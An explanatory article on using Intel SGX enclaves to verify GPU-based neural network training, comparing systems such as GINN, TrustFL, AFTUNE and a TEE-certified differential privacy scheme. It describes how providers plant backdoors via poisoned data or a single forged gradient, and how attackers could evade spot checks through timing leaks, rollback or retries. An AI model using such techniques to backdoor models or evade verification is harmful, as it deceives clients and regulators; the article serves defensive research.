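# Protecting the integrity of neural network training with Intel SGX enclaves and GPUs

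## Why outsourced training needs checking, and what an enclave can do

Training a large neural network takes more computing power than most organisations own, so many of them rent it. The client sends data and settings to a cloud provider, which trains the model on its graphics processors (GPUs) and returns it. Training has integrity if the returned model is the one that the agreed data, code and settings would have produced. One way to secure this integrity is to have an enclave, a small protected region inside an ordinary processor, supervise the GPU.

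*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022) uses the example of a company that outsources the training of a traffic sign classifier. It uses this case because the images are public, so the company has no secret to keep, yet a bad model can endanger drivers and pedestrians. The company uploads the images, downloads the trained model and tests it on signs that it held back. Even if the model scores well, it may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes it give the attacker's answer when a trigger appears in the input. For example, a small coloured patch might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

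Someone who controls the GPU can plant a backdoor without much difficulty. The attacker stamps a trigger pattern on some of the training images, changes their labels and otherwise trains the model normally. Of more than 600 models that Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trained under attack, 267 did well on both clean and triggered images. These included 124 traffic-sign classifiers that were at least 95% accurate on clean images and gave the attacker's label for at least 85% of triggered ones. Testing on held-out data will reveal skipped or botched training, but not a backdoor like this.

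The backdoor is also hard to find after training. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, needs many clean inputs and has worked only for fairly small triggers. Retraining the model does not reliably remove the backdoor either. These limits have led to interest in protecting the training run itself.

The model's owner can also be the one who cheats. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that has promised its users differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. Keeping the promise means adding noise during training, which makes the model worse, so the company gains by quietly leaving the noise out. A regulator who wants proof of compliance is in much the same position as the traffic-sign company.

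### What a training step computes

Training is a long loop. At each turn the program takes a small batch of examples and runs them through the layers of the network, which is the forward pass. A loss function L measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and produces the gradient ∇L, which has one entry for every weight in the network and gives the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Finally the program moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

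W(t+1) = W(t) − α∇L(W(t))

Here W(t) is the weights after t updates, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales each update. Each update is one training step. A run may go through the whole dataset hundreds of times, and for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues consider more than a million steps common.

Most real training uses a variant of this rule. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a decaying sum of recent ones, which smooths the differences between batches. Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradients and uses it to give each weight its own step size. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the clipped gradients over the batch, and adds Gaussian noise scaled in proportion to C before the update.

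Nearly all the arithmetic in training is in the forward and backward passes, mostly as large matrix products. The plain gradient descent update needs only a multiplication and a subtraction per weight, so a slow machine can handle the updates. It can also check any single step done by a fast machine by repeating it, because the same weights, batch and random seeds give the same gradient, up to small rounding differences.

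### What SGX provides

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine and can prove to outsiders which code it runs. Intel's TEE for single processes is Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which first appeared in its Skylake processors. *ExclaveFL* (2024) explains that newer designs such as AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine isolated this way is usually called a confidential virtual machine.

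An SGX enclave occupies a reserved part of the computer's memory. According to *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), the processor keeps everything there encrypted and authenticated, and decrypts a word only when loading it into the chip. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read the contents in plain form or change them without detection.

Code outside the enclave can call into it only through ecalls, which are entry points that the developer fixed before building it. Code inside has to make ocalls, which are calls out of the enclave, for anything the operating system supplies, such as a file or access to the GPU. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a delay of 3.9 microseconds for each deliberate exit, which adds up if a program crosses the boundary often. Everything outside the enclave is untrusted, including the GPU, so a gradient that the GPU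 returns may be wrong, and encrypting the enclave's memory does not correct it.

Remote attestation lets a client in another country check that an enclave exists and is running the expected program. When the enclave loads, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of its initial code and data, called the "measurement", which changes if even one byte is altered. The hardware puts this measurement in a report and signs it. The client verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected. In Chiron, the enclaves embed every message of their key exchange in such signed reports, so the operator cannot insert itself between the two ends of the resulting encrypted channel. In GINN, the client sends the key to its dataset only after attestation succeeds.

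An enclave can also hold its own signing key. If that key never leaves protected memory, a signature made with it on a trained model is evidence that the attested program signed the model, and a user can check the signature long after training has ended.

Attestation identifies the program running in an enclave, but somebody still has to read that program and decide whether it does the right thing. For this reason Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, kept the runtime of their system Myelin to about 1,500 lines of code, where a conventional numerical library would have added over 100,000. Attestation also doesn't distinguish between identical enclaves, so the operator can start several and switch the client's messages among them. Chiron needs an extra random identifier to prevent this. Finally, attestation requires trust in Intel, in its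 private key and in the keys it assigns to each processor. Hynes and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and published attacks on SGX have made it harder to accept.

### Why neither simple design works

A client can have the whole model trained inside an enclave. The client attests the training program, sends the data over the encrypted channel and receives a signed model. This largely protects the integrity of training, but it is slow. Ge and colleagues found that training in a CPU TEE was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower than on a GPU for language models, and about 20 times slower for a small image classifier. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020) estimate in *GOAT*, the preprint of GINN, that training inside an enclave can take months for large networks and millions of records.

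The other plan is to run all the training on the GPU at full speed and trust the provider. Most clients rent GPUs this way today, but the traffic-sign company would still have no way to check that the provider trained its model correctly.

A compromise suggests itself. Let the GPU run the two expensive passes and hand its gradient to the enclave, which does the cheap update and keeps the official copy of the weights. This sounds safer than it is. Suppose the attacker has already prepared a set of backdoored weights W\*. At the last step the GPU ignores the batch and reports

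g = (W(t) − W\*) / α

The enclave applies the update rule correctly, computes W(t) − αg, and gets W\*. A single false gradient has replaced the entire model, erasing the effect of the correctly computed steps before it. Ge and colleagues describe a slower version, in which a company trains a second model without privacy protection and sends the enclave gradients that move the official model towards it. In both cases, the enclave cannot determine from the gradient alone whether it was computed from the right images.

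The enclave has to check the GPU's work with much less computation than redoing all of it would take. Some recent GPUs avoid this problem because they have a protected mode of their own, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), but many GPUs in use do not. Ge and colleagues list the V100, the A100 and the RTX 4090 as having no TEE support, and they point out that GPUs are expensive and owners replace them slowly.

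### From Chiron to GINN

Early systems trained models entirely inside enclaves to keep information secret. Chiron, from March 2018, lets a customer use a provider's training service without revealing any data to the provider, while the provider keeps its model design hidden from the customer. Hunt and colleagues ruled out GPUs because they knew of no way to protect data on a GPU from its operator. They accepted that a provider might skip the training or deliver a poor model, and left the customer to check the model's integrity by testing it on held-out data, a test that a backdoored model can pass.

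Myelin, which came out in July 2018, is for parties such as hospitals or banks that want to pool their data without revealing it to one another. Its enclave trains with differential privacy and avoids memory access patterns that would expose the data.

Both teams reported that the enclave slowed training only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, Chiron ran 4 to 20% slower than the same software without protection. With Myelin, one pass over that data took 6.68 minutes, compared with 6.12 for unprotected training on the same CPU. But Chiron needed a version of SGX that no processor on the market yet supported, so Hunt and colleagues estimated part of the overhead from a model. The chip that Hynes and colleagues name, a Xeon E5-2690 v4, predates Skylake and has no SGX, which suggests that they simulated the enclave. On real SGX hardware, Tramèr and Boneh measured heavy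 slowdowns once a network exceeded the 128 MB of protected memory. Still, for small models the main slowdown seems to come from giving up the GPU, which a faster enclave would not fix.

Slalom, from June 2018, used the GPU again, but only for inference, which means running a trained model. The enclave sends each linear layer to the GPU, tests the returned matrix product with a randomized check that takes far less computation than the multiplication, and computes the rest itself. In VGG16, a widely used image network, the rest is about 1.5% of the work. Throughput was 6 to 20 times that of running everything in the enclave. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Slalom saves much of its time by preparing parts of the check in advance from the model's weights, but in training the weights change at every step. It also converts all numbers to integers within a fixed range, which is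 harder in training because weight magnitudes shift widely.

The next step was to check only part of the training. TrustFL (2020) did this for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and share only their model updates. The coordinator cannot see whether a participant did the training. In *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants*, Zhang, Li and colleagues let each participant train on a GPU and use an enclave to verify the work. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes these checks as random. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), the participant first commits to its results with a tree of hashes, so it cannot change them once a check is due. The same survey reports a performance gain of one to two orders of magnitude over federated learning done wholly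 in TEEs.

GOAT appeared in October 2020 and applied sampling to cloud training, where one client uses one provider for one long training run. The enclave picks the batches, performs every update and recomputes a random selection of the GPU's steps. It also clips gradients, meaning it cuts them down to a fixed limit before using them, so the one-step takeover described above no longer works. Unlike Chiron and Myelin, GOAT does not keep the training data private from the GPU, which is acceptable for images of traffic signs but not for hospital records. The same team published the work as GINN at the CODASPY security conference in April 2022.

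In both versions of their paper, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues present their system as the first to protect the integrity of training by verifying randomly chosen steps inside a TEE. That claim is too broad given TrustFL, which appeared in the same year as their preprint, GOAT. They may not have known about TrustFL then, but GINN still doesn't cite it in 2022, about two years later. A more defensible claim is that GINN combines random checks with clipping in outsourced training and tests the combination against backdoor attacks.

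The system of Ge and colleagues, from September 2026, divides the work the same way. The GPU computes gradients, and a CPU TEE holds the weights, performs the updates and recomputes a random sample of steps. But the workloads include language models, and the TEE also generates the privacy noise that a company would be tempted to leave out.

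## What the attacker controls and what the certificate promises

Whether spot checks are enough depends on who might cheat, which parts of the machine they control and what they hope to gain. A threat model lists the attacker's powers and the parts of the system that users must trust. In GINN, the attacker is whoever controls the rented machine, which could be the cloud provider, a rogue employee or an intruder.

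### The attacker in GINN

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything except the processor chip and the code inside the enclave, including the operating system, ordinary memory, the GPU and the network connection to the client. The attacker can insert, change or delete training inputs outside the enclave, and can report a false gradient at any step. The attacker also knows the network's structure, the training algorithm and the data, so GINN's security does not depend on a secret design.

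The certificate's guarantee depends on the enclave keeping its signing key and its choice of steps to check secret. Anyone who had the key could sign any model, and anyone who could predict the checks could avoid detection by tampering only with the other steps. An attacker who breaks into the enclave therefore defeats the scheme.

GINN assumes that the client is honest, that it sends its data over an authenticated channel, and that the data contain no malicious examples. If someone had added mislabelled stop signs to the public image collection before the traffic-sign company downloaded it, the enclave would still train on those images as instructed. The company would then receive a backdoored classifier with a valid certificate.

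Asvadishirehjini and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not block the service. This is unrealistic if taken literally, because whoever owns a machine can switch it off. But doing so only leaves the client without a certificate, which the client will notice.

Rollback is a subtler gap. An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so it must store anything it needs to remember on a disk that the attacker controls. Encryption and authentication prevent the attacker from forging this stored state, but the attacker can still return an older, genuine copy. For protection against this, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues refer readers to ROTE, a 2017 system by Matetic and colleagues in which enclaves on several machines keep counters for one another so that they can detect an out-of-date copy.

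### Why testing the finished model is not enough

The attacker wants a model that passes the client's tests but contains a backdoor. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues think real attackers would probably plant it by using one false gradient at the last step to replace the whole model, because this is simple. Training is harder to verify than inference, partly because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer, which takes longer than the forward pass.

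If clients could reliably find backdoors in a finished model, they would have less need to watch the training, but the detectors that Asvadishirehjini and colleagues discuss are not that reliable. ABS, a successor to Neural Cleanse, needs far fewer clean images, but it assumes that each neuron responsible for the backdoor can trigger it on its own, which Asvadishirehjini and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Both detectors date from 2019, so their weaknesses are little evidence of what a better detector could do.

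Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of verifiable federated learning, cite a proof that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, because the detector cannot distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. No efficient detector, including any invented later, can therefore catch every backdoor. But the proof shows only that such backdoors exist, and others, such as one triggered by a coloured patch on a stop sign, may still be easy to find.

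Language models have the same problem. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, covers only threats the testers already know about. They describe an employee of the provider who adds poisoned examples to the training set and removes them after training. Inspecting the dataset will then reveal nothing, and testers won't see the backdoor in the model unless they know the trigger. Clients can also plant a harmless backdoor of their own in the data and look for it in the finished model, but according to Jin and colleagues, this catches only a provider who skipped the training altogether.

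Checking the gradients during training removes the need to search for a backdoor's trigger. The enclave compares the GPU's gradient with the correct one, and a false gradient fails the comparison regardless of which backdoor the attacker was trying to plant.

### What the enclave signs

If no check has failed by the end of the run, the GINN enclave signs this message:

SHA256( SHA256(W) ‖ v ‖ SHA256(D) ‖ K )

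Here W is the final weights, v is the model's version number, D is the training dataset, and K is the client's public key. The symbol ‖ joins the items end to end. SHA256 is a standard cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output.

To check the certificate, the traffic-sign company hashes the weights it downloaded and its own copy of the images, rebuilds the message and verifies the signature with the enclave's public key. It must also confirm through remote attestation that this key belongs to an enclave running the expected program. If both checks pass, the company can conclude that the program trained on exactly these images, finished with exactly these weights and found no error in the steps it checked. If the provider changes even one weight after the enclave signs, the signature will not verify.

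The message does not include the learning rate, the number of steps, the clipping limit or the verification rate. The company knows which settings it requested, but a car maker that later buys the classifier may not. The car maker can rely on the certificate only if the settings are part of the program whose measurement it checks, or if it has another trustworthy record of them.

The certificate is also only statistical evidence that the unchecked steps were correct. If the enclave checks each step with probability 0.1, a run with one tampered step has a 90% chance of getting a certificate. With 50 tampered steps, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues aim for a 0.999 probability of catching a run that contains enough tampered steps. The probability that a certified model is clean is different, because it also depends on how likely the provider was to cheat.

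Even a perfectly executed training run can produce a bad model. The certificate does not show that the training images were clean or that the classifier can read a sign in fog. It also does not cover attacks on the model after training, such as inputs altered to fool it.

The certificate does not show that the training data or the model stayed secret. The GPU receives the images in plaintext and needs the current weights to compute each gradient, so the provider can copy both.

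Rizzini and colleagues caution that old certificates are harder to audit, because checking evidence from a TEE depends on services that the hardware maker runs and on chains of keys that change over time. They conclude that such evidence works for people who trust those services and keys, but is not a proof that anyone can verify independently.

### When the cheat is a participant

In federated learning, the suspected attacker is one of the participants. *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021) describes how a participant can cheat by making up data, choosing examples selectively, using fewer examples than agreed or not training properly. The coordinator cannot easily detect this from the updates, because honest participants train on different data, so their updates differ too.

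In Zhang and colleagues' TrustFL, an enclave on each participant's machine checks the work. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* reports that TrustFL selects the training data by a rule that varies but is deterministic. This should make it harder for a participant to use only convenient examples, since the enclave can work out which ones the rule required.

GINN assumes that the training data is supplied honestly, which is hard to defend here because the person who might tamper with the training also supplies the data. Rizzini and colleagues note that a participant can commit to poisoned examples, train on them exactly as agreed and pass every check. Checks on the computation are more useful against participants who want to save themselves work.

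Very few checks may be enough to deter a participant whose only motive is saving money. In *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, each participant pays a deposit when joining, which can be as small as the cost of one stage of training. The paper proves that testing about two of the participant's operations then makes honesty the better financial choice. But a saboteur may be willing to lose the deposit.

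### When the provider never reveals the model

Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for companies that fine-tune their own language models for clients, which means training an existing model further on the client's data. The client uses the result through an online service and never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them as the traffic-sign company does. It also has no direct way to tell whether the model answering its questions is the one it paid for. A provider could fine-tune the model correctly and then serve a cheaper one, or return stored answers to similar questions. AFTUNE therefore has to cover inference as well as training.

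The checks need a trusted starting point, so AFTUNE requires the provider to publish a hash of the base model before making any fine-tuning agreement. Jin and colleagues argue that, at that stage, the provider cannot have prepared the model to attack a particular client. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out a backdoor meant for every client.

Many of the attacks in this setting are ways for the provider to save money. For example, a client might pay for three passes over 100,000 training examples and get one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. Cheating on this scale affects much of the run, but an attacker planting a backdoor may need to change very little of it.

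AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, and an enclave recomputes a sample of them. Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 examples, using blocks of four layers by eight training steps.

| What the provider does | Blocks the client has checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
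| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, only where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

A provider who skips work is easy to catch with random checks. Poisoned data are much harder to find this way, but the client can have a good chance of finding them with fewer checks by concentrating on the blocks where the data enter. A one-off change to the weights is the hardest to catch, since a client that checks half of the run will still miss it half the time. GINN's gradient clipping is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

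### When the company has to convince a regulator

Ge and colleagues consider a company that has to prove it added the privacy noise it promised. The company controls the GPU and the machine around the CPU TEE, chooses the model, and runs the training pipeline. It could add less noise or use larger batches than it declared, reuse old noise, clip gradients loosely or not at all, or apply the privacy measures at only some of the steps. The worry has some basis in practice, since Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 audit which found that one component of Apple's differential privacy system was uploading data with the protection switched off.

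The company is assumed to cheat to get a more accurate model. In the experiments, 50 tampered steps improved the model's score by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. The system is therefore designed to catch runs with at least 50 tampered steps and may miss runs with fewer.

This is a sensible compromise if the company wants accuracy. But someone who wanted to expose one person's record could use the same few steps to submit false gradients that each depend on that record. In the worst case that Ge and colleagues analyse, the privacy loss could then be hundreds of times greater than promised. They say their experiments do not rule out such an attack. Their analysis also covers only the gradients that the GPU submits, so it would not apply if the company altered the dataset before training.

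A company that holds its own data can also try again after a failed run. With 50 tampered steps and a verification rate of 0.1, it would need about 134 attempts for an even chance of getting a certificate. With 100 tampered steps it would need about 26,000, so retrying is mainly a danger when the company tampers with few steps. To prevent retries, Ge and colleagues have the TEE record each failure in encrypted storage, after which the same TEE instance should not certify another run. This works only if the company cannot restore the storage to its state before the failure, which requires rollback protection that GINN leaves to other systems.

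## How the enclave directs the GPU and spot-checks its work

GINN's spot checks work only if the GPU has to return each gradient before an attacker can know whether the enclave will check it. They also work only against attackers who need to tamper with many steps.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose the traffic-sign company rents a machine that runs GINN. After remote attestation, the company sends the enclave the key to its encrypted images. The enclave decrypts the images, verifies that nobody altered them in transit, and passes them to the GPU in plaintext. The enclave also sets the network's starting weights to random values. If the GPU set them instead, the attacker could start with a network that already had a backdoor.

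At the start of each step, the enclave sends the GPU several seeds. A seed is a short number that a generator uses to produce a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and anyone with the same seed can reproduce the sequence. One seed determines which images go into the batch. Each layer that needs randomness also gets its own seed. A dropout layer, for example, switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

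The seeds stop the attacker from picking convenient batches and claiming they were chosen at random. They also let the enclave repeat a step later with the same batch and dropout pattern.

The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and sends the gradient to the enclave. The enclave clips the gradient, which limits how far a false gradient can move the model, and updates the weights. It then saves a snapshot of the training state outside the enclave, in memory that the attacker controls.

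Asvadishirehjini and colleagues protect each snapshot with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The enclave derives the key from its session key and the step number, so the attacker can't alter a snapshot or pass off the one from step 400 as the one from step 500. The attacker can still delete a snapshot, so the enclave has to count a missing one as a failed check. Otherwise, the attacker could avoid any check by deleting the snapshot it requires.

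The enclave then decides at random whether to verify the step. If it chooses to verify, it saves the GPU's report and adds the job to a queue while the GPU continues with the next step. To check step 500, for example, the enclave loads the weights from the end of step 499, regenerates the batch and dropout patterns from the seeds, and runs the forward and backward passes itself. It then compares its gradient with the GPU's, allowing for small rounding differences. The enclave does not have to repeat the weight update because it performed it the first time.

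The enclave can detect tampering at a training step only by checking that step. If the GPU tampers with step 500 and the enclave checks step 501 but not step 500, the enclave starts from weights that are already corrupted, and a correct gradient for those weights passes the check.

The enclave signs the certificate at the end only if every check has passed. GINN does not roll a failed run back to the last good snapshot.

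### Why the gradient has to come first

If the enclave announced at the start of step 500 that it would check that step, a compromised GPU would compute step 500 correctly and tamper with unannounced steps instead. The enclave could check 90% of the run this way and never find anything wrong.

The GPU therefore has to commit to its answer first by handing over something it cannot change later. In GINN, the gradient is this commitment, because the enclave has already received and used it by the time a check begins. To transfer less data, a system can require a cryptographic hash of the result instead.

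People spot-checked outsourced computing long before anyone applied the method to neural networks. Jin and colleagues cite earlier spot checks that caught remote computers skipping tasks or making up results. They also mention volunteer computing projects, which mixed in tasks with known answers to find unreliable participants.

An enclave can accidentally reveal which step it will check if it needs extra data for the check. GINN can replace much of the recomputation with Freivalds' check, a fast randomized test of a matrix product. The enclave then needs the matrix products from the GPU's two passes as well as the gradient. For networks with batch normalization, which rescales values using the mean and standard deviation of the batch, it also needs those statistics. A GPU normally overwrites these intermediate results once it has finished with them. If the enclave asks the GPU to keep them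 for step 500 before receiving that step's gradient, the attacker can tell from the request that it must compute that step correctly.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues have GINN save the intermediate results when it selects a step, but they do not specify when the GPU must send them to the enclave. One safe method would be for the GPU to send a hash of the intermediate results with every gradient. The enclave could then request the results themselves only at the steps it had chosen. The GPU would have to hash the results at every step and keep them until the enclave had chosen.

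Another safe method would be for the enclave to wait for the gradient and then have the GPU rerun the chosen step to produce the matrix products. By then the attacker can no longer make a false gradient pass, because the correct products lead to a different gradient and incorrect ones will almost certainly fail Freivalds' check.

Even a late request gives an attacker some warning, though. An operator who has just tampered with step 500 knows the check will fail when the enclave requests that step's matrix products. The operator could switch off the machine before the enclave finishes the check and records the result. That run will not produce a certificate, but without rollback protection the operator may be able to restart it from an earlier state and hope the enclave doesn't check the tampered step next time. Hashing all the steps does not remove this warning, because the enclave still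 has to request the full data. To avoid giving a warning, it would have to delay those requests until the end of the run or request the same data at every step.

### Late coin tosses and provisional updates

Ge and colleagues specify the order of events more precisely. In their system, the GPU submits the step number, the list of examples in the batch and the gradient. The TEE first checks that the list matches the batch seed, then uses randomness generated inside the TEE to select the step for checking with probability p. Because this selection happens only after the gradient arrives, there is no schedule of checks for an attacker to steal. An enclave that drew up a schedule in advance would have to keep it secret for the whole run.

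The attacker can still measure how long the TEE takes to respond. If a check slows the TEE down, the attacker can infer that the TEE selected the previous step, but can't use this to predict the next check because each coin toss is independent. A leak that exposed the current choice before the GPU submitted its gradient would be much more serious, and Ge and colleagues leave such leaks out of their analysis. They suggest making every response take the same time, or starting the checks from a background queue after the gradient has arrived.

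In both GINN and the newer system, training continues without waiting for the checks. Ge and colleagues call their version "hungry updating". The TEE applies each gradient immediately, even at steps it has selected for checking, and the resulting weights remain provisional. Any failed check aborts the run, and the TEE issues the certificate only after every queued check has passed.

This delay does not weaken the guarantee for a client who only uses the certified model. However, the enclave may detect a tampered step only after hours of further training, all of which is then wasted. Waiting for each check to finish would avoid this waste but leave the GPU idle during every check.

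The queue stays under control if the TEE has enough workers, which are processes that each recompute one step at a time:

n ≥ p × (time for one worker to check a step) / (time for one training step)

Here n is the number of workers. If a check takes 40 times as long as a training step and p is 0.1, the TEE needs four workers to keep up. With fewer, the queue grows, and either training has to pause or the client has to wait at the end.

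Ge and colleagues also reduce the amount of data that passes between the enclave and the GPU. In GINN, the GPU sends the gradient to the enclave at every step and must receive the updated weights before it can start the next one. ResNet34, an image network that Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested, has about 21 million weights. At four bytes per weight, each step transfers roughly 84 MB in each direction.

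Differentially private training clips the gradient of each example separately. The GPU does the clipping, averages the results and sends the TEE a single gradient, because sending every example's gradient would multiply the traffic by the batch size. The TEE repeats the clipping only at the steps it checks.

The TEE sends the GPU only a short seed. The GPU keeps its own copy of the weights, uses the seed to generate the same privacy noise as the TEE, and applies the same update. The attacker gains nothing by altering this copy, because the TEE never reads from it. Gradients computed from altered weights will not match the TEE's own results when the TEE checks them.

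The TEE releases the noise seed for each step only after it has received the gradient, and it derives these seeds from a master seed that it never shares. If the GPU had the seed earlier, it could compute the noise and subtract as much of it from the gradient as the clipping limit allowed. The noise that the TEE then added would partly cancel out without the TEE detecting it, and the model would have less privacy protection than the company had promised.

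### How many steps the enclave has to check

GINN's Theorem 1 gives the verification rate needed to catch at least one tampered step with a desired probability q. If M of the T total steps are tampered with, the share of tampered steps is c = M/T.

The proof assumes that the enclave makes ⌈pT⌉ checks, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each check finds a tampered step with probability c, so the probability that every check misses is

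(1 − c)^⌈pT⌉

This must be no more than 1 − q. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − c), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

⌈pT⌉ ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − c)

Rounding up adds less than one, so pT + 1 is always greater than ⌈pT⌉. It must therefore also be greater than the right-hand side, and rearranging gives the theorem:

p > (1/T) × [ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − c) − 1]

The −1 comes entirely from the rounding, and it makes the formula necessary but not quite sufficient for the desired probability. For example, if the ratio of logarithms is 10.2, the enclave needs 11 checks, but the formula would allow pT = 9.5, which rounds up to only 10. Leaving out the −1 fixes this, and the difference is negligible in a run with thousands of checks.

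When only a small share of the steps are tampered steps, ln(1 − c) is close to −c, or −M/T. The total number of steps then cancels out, leaving a simple rule:

p ≈ ln(1 / (1 − q)) / M

For a 0.999 probability of detection, the logarithm is about 6.9, so p ≈ 6.9/M. If a run is twice as long but has the same number of tampered steps, the share of steps to check stays the same, so the number of checks doubles.

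This rule closely matches the published figures. For 70 tampered steps in a run of a million, it gives a rate of 0.099, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report about 0.1. In their ImageNet experiments, one attack took 280 tampered steps, for which the rule gives 0.025 and they report 0.024. Another took 2,540 tampered steps, and both figures are 0.0027.

In GOAT, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues give a similar example with a rate of five tampered steps in every 100,000, again with p at about 0.1. That value is right for a run of about 1.4 million steps, which would contain 70 tampered steps. A run of only 100,000 steps would contain five, and the rule would give p ≈ 1.4. A probability can't exceed 1, so the approximation breaks down when the attacker needs to tamper with only a few steps.

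The exact calculation is simple if the enclave tosses a separate coin for each step. Each tampered step escapes with probability 1 − p, so the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^M

| Tampered steps (M) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.025 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 11.9% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 22.4% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 71.8% | 99.5% |
| 70 | 50.5% | 83.0% | 99.94% |
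| 280 | 94.0% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

At a verification rate of 0.1, the enclave has only a 41% chance of catching an attacker who tampers with five steps. Raising this to 99.9% would require checking about 75% of the steps. Catching a single tampered step with the same probability would require checking 99.9% of them, and the GPU would then save almost no time. Spot checks are therefore useful only if the attacker has to tamper with dozens of steps, and GINN relies on clipping to force this.

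If a provider skips 10% of the steps to save money, 66 random checks will catch it with 99.9% probability, however long the run is. Detecting tampering in 70 of a million steps with the same probability takes nearly 99,000 checks. If 0.5% of the steps are corrupt, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues suggest checking 1% of all steps to detect the corruption with 99.99% probability. By their formula, about 1,840 checks are enough, less than 0.2% of a million-step run.

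### Where the attacker strikes and how many checks there are

The theorem assumes that every step has the same independent probability of being corrupt, as if the attacker tampered at random, but real attackers choose when to tamper. In experiments by Asvadishirehjini and colleagues, the attacker trains honestly up to a chosen point and then tampers with one step after another until the backdoor works. If the backdoor later fades, the attacker starts tampering again. The researchers also tried tampering at random steps, but those attacks did not succeed.

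The formula 1 − (1 − p)^M requires only that the enclave's coin tosses be random, so the guarantee does not depend on this assumption. An attacker who tampers with 50 steps faces 50 coin tosses, whether the steps are consecutive or spread across the run. Ge and colleagues extend this to attackers who adapt to everything that has happened so far, provided each gradient arrives before the coin toss for that step.

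Timing affects how much an attacker gains from each tampered step. Ge and colleagues found that a false gradient had the most effect on the final weights about 20% of the way through training for RoBERTa, a language model, and about 10% of the way through for GPT-2. The TEE can check more often during the sensitive period. For example, it could keep the average rate at 0.1 by checking 20% of the steps in the most sensitive quarter of the run and about 6.7% of the rest. The chance of catching at least one of ten tampered steps in that quarter would rise from 65% to 89%, but the chance for ten steps elsewhere would fall to 50%. Ge and colleagues describe varying the rate as an option, but they used a uniform rate in all their experiments.

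The theorem also assumes a fixed number of checks, although GINN's enclave decides randomly and independently at each step whether to check. This hardly matters in a run of a million steps with p = 0.1, where the number of checks will usually be within a few hundred of 100,000. It matters more in short runs. When Ge and colleagues measured their system's speed, they used a fixed number of checks, which for one image classifier was four in 200 steps. If each step were instead checked independently with probability 0.02, about 2% of such runs would have no checks.

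A fixed number of checks avoids this, but it makes the timing leak more useful to an attacker. If the enclave checks exactly 100 of 1,000 steps and the attacker can detect each check from the response times, then after the hundredth check the attacker knows that the remaining steps, about nine on average, are safe to tamper with. With independent coin tosses at p = 0.1, tampering with nine steps would carry a 61% risk of detection. Nine steps may not be enough to plant a backdoor in a model with tight clipping, but there is no good reason to leave them exposed.

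### TrustFL and other checks after training

In TrustFL, an earlier federated learning system by Zhang and colleagues, the enclave verifies a participant's work only after the GPU has done it, whereas GINN's enclave performs every update during training.

The participant commits to its results with a tree of hashes, which *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* identifies as a Merkle hash tree. The participant hashes each result, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits the participant to every result, because changing any of them would change the root. If the verifier later asks for one result out of 1,024, the participant can show that the result belongs to the tree by supplying ten other hashes.

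*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022), a survey, explains that sampled checking requires a backup of the training state every few iterations, so that the enclave can start each check from a backup instead of repeating the run from the beginning. More frequent backups use more storage but make each check shorter. The survey cites one scheme in which a participant who completes 90% of the training rounds honestly has only a 1% chance of skipping the rest undetected. About 44 random checks would achieve this, since 0.9^44 is just under 0.01.

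If the enclave checks the work afterwards, the GPU can train without waiting for it, but the enclave cannot limit each update as it happens. An attacker could replace the whole model in one step, and a random check would detect this only if it covered that step. According to Ge and colleagues, the features GINN added to TrustFL's approach are gradient clipping and asynchronous verification.

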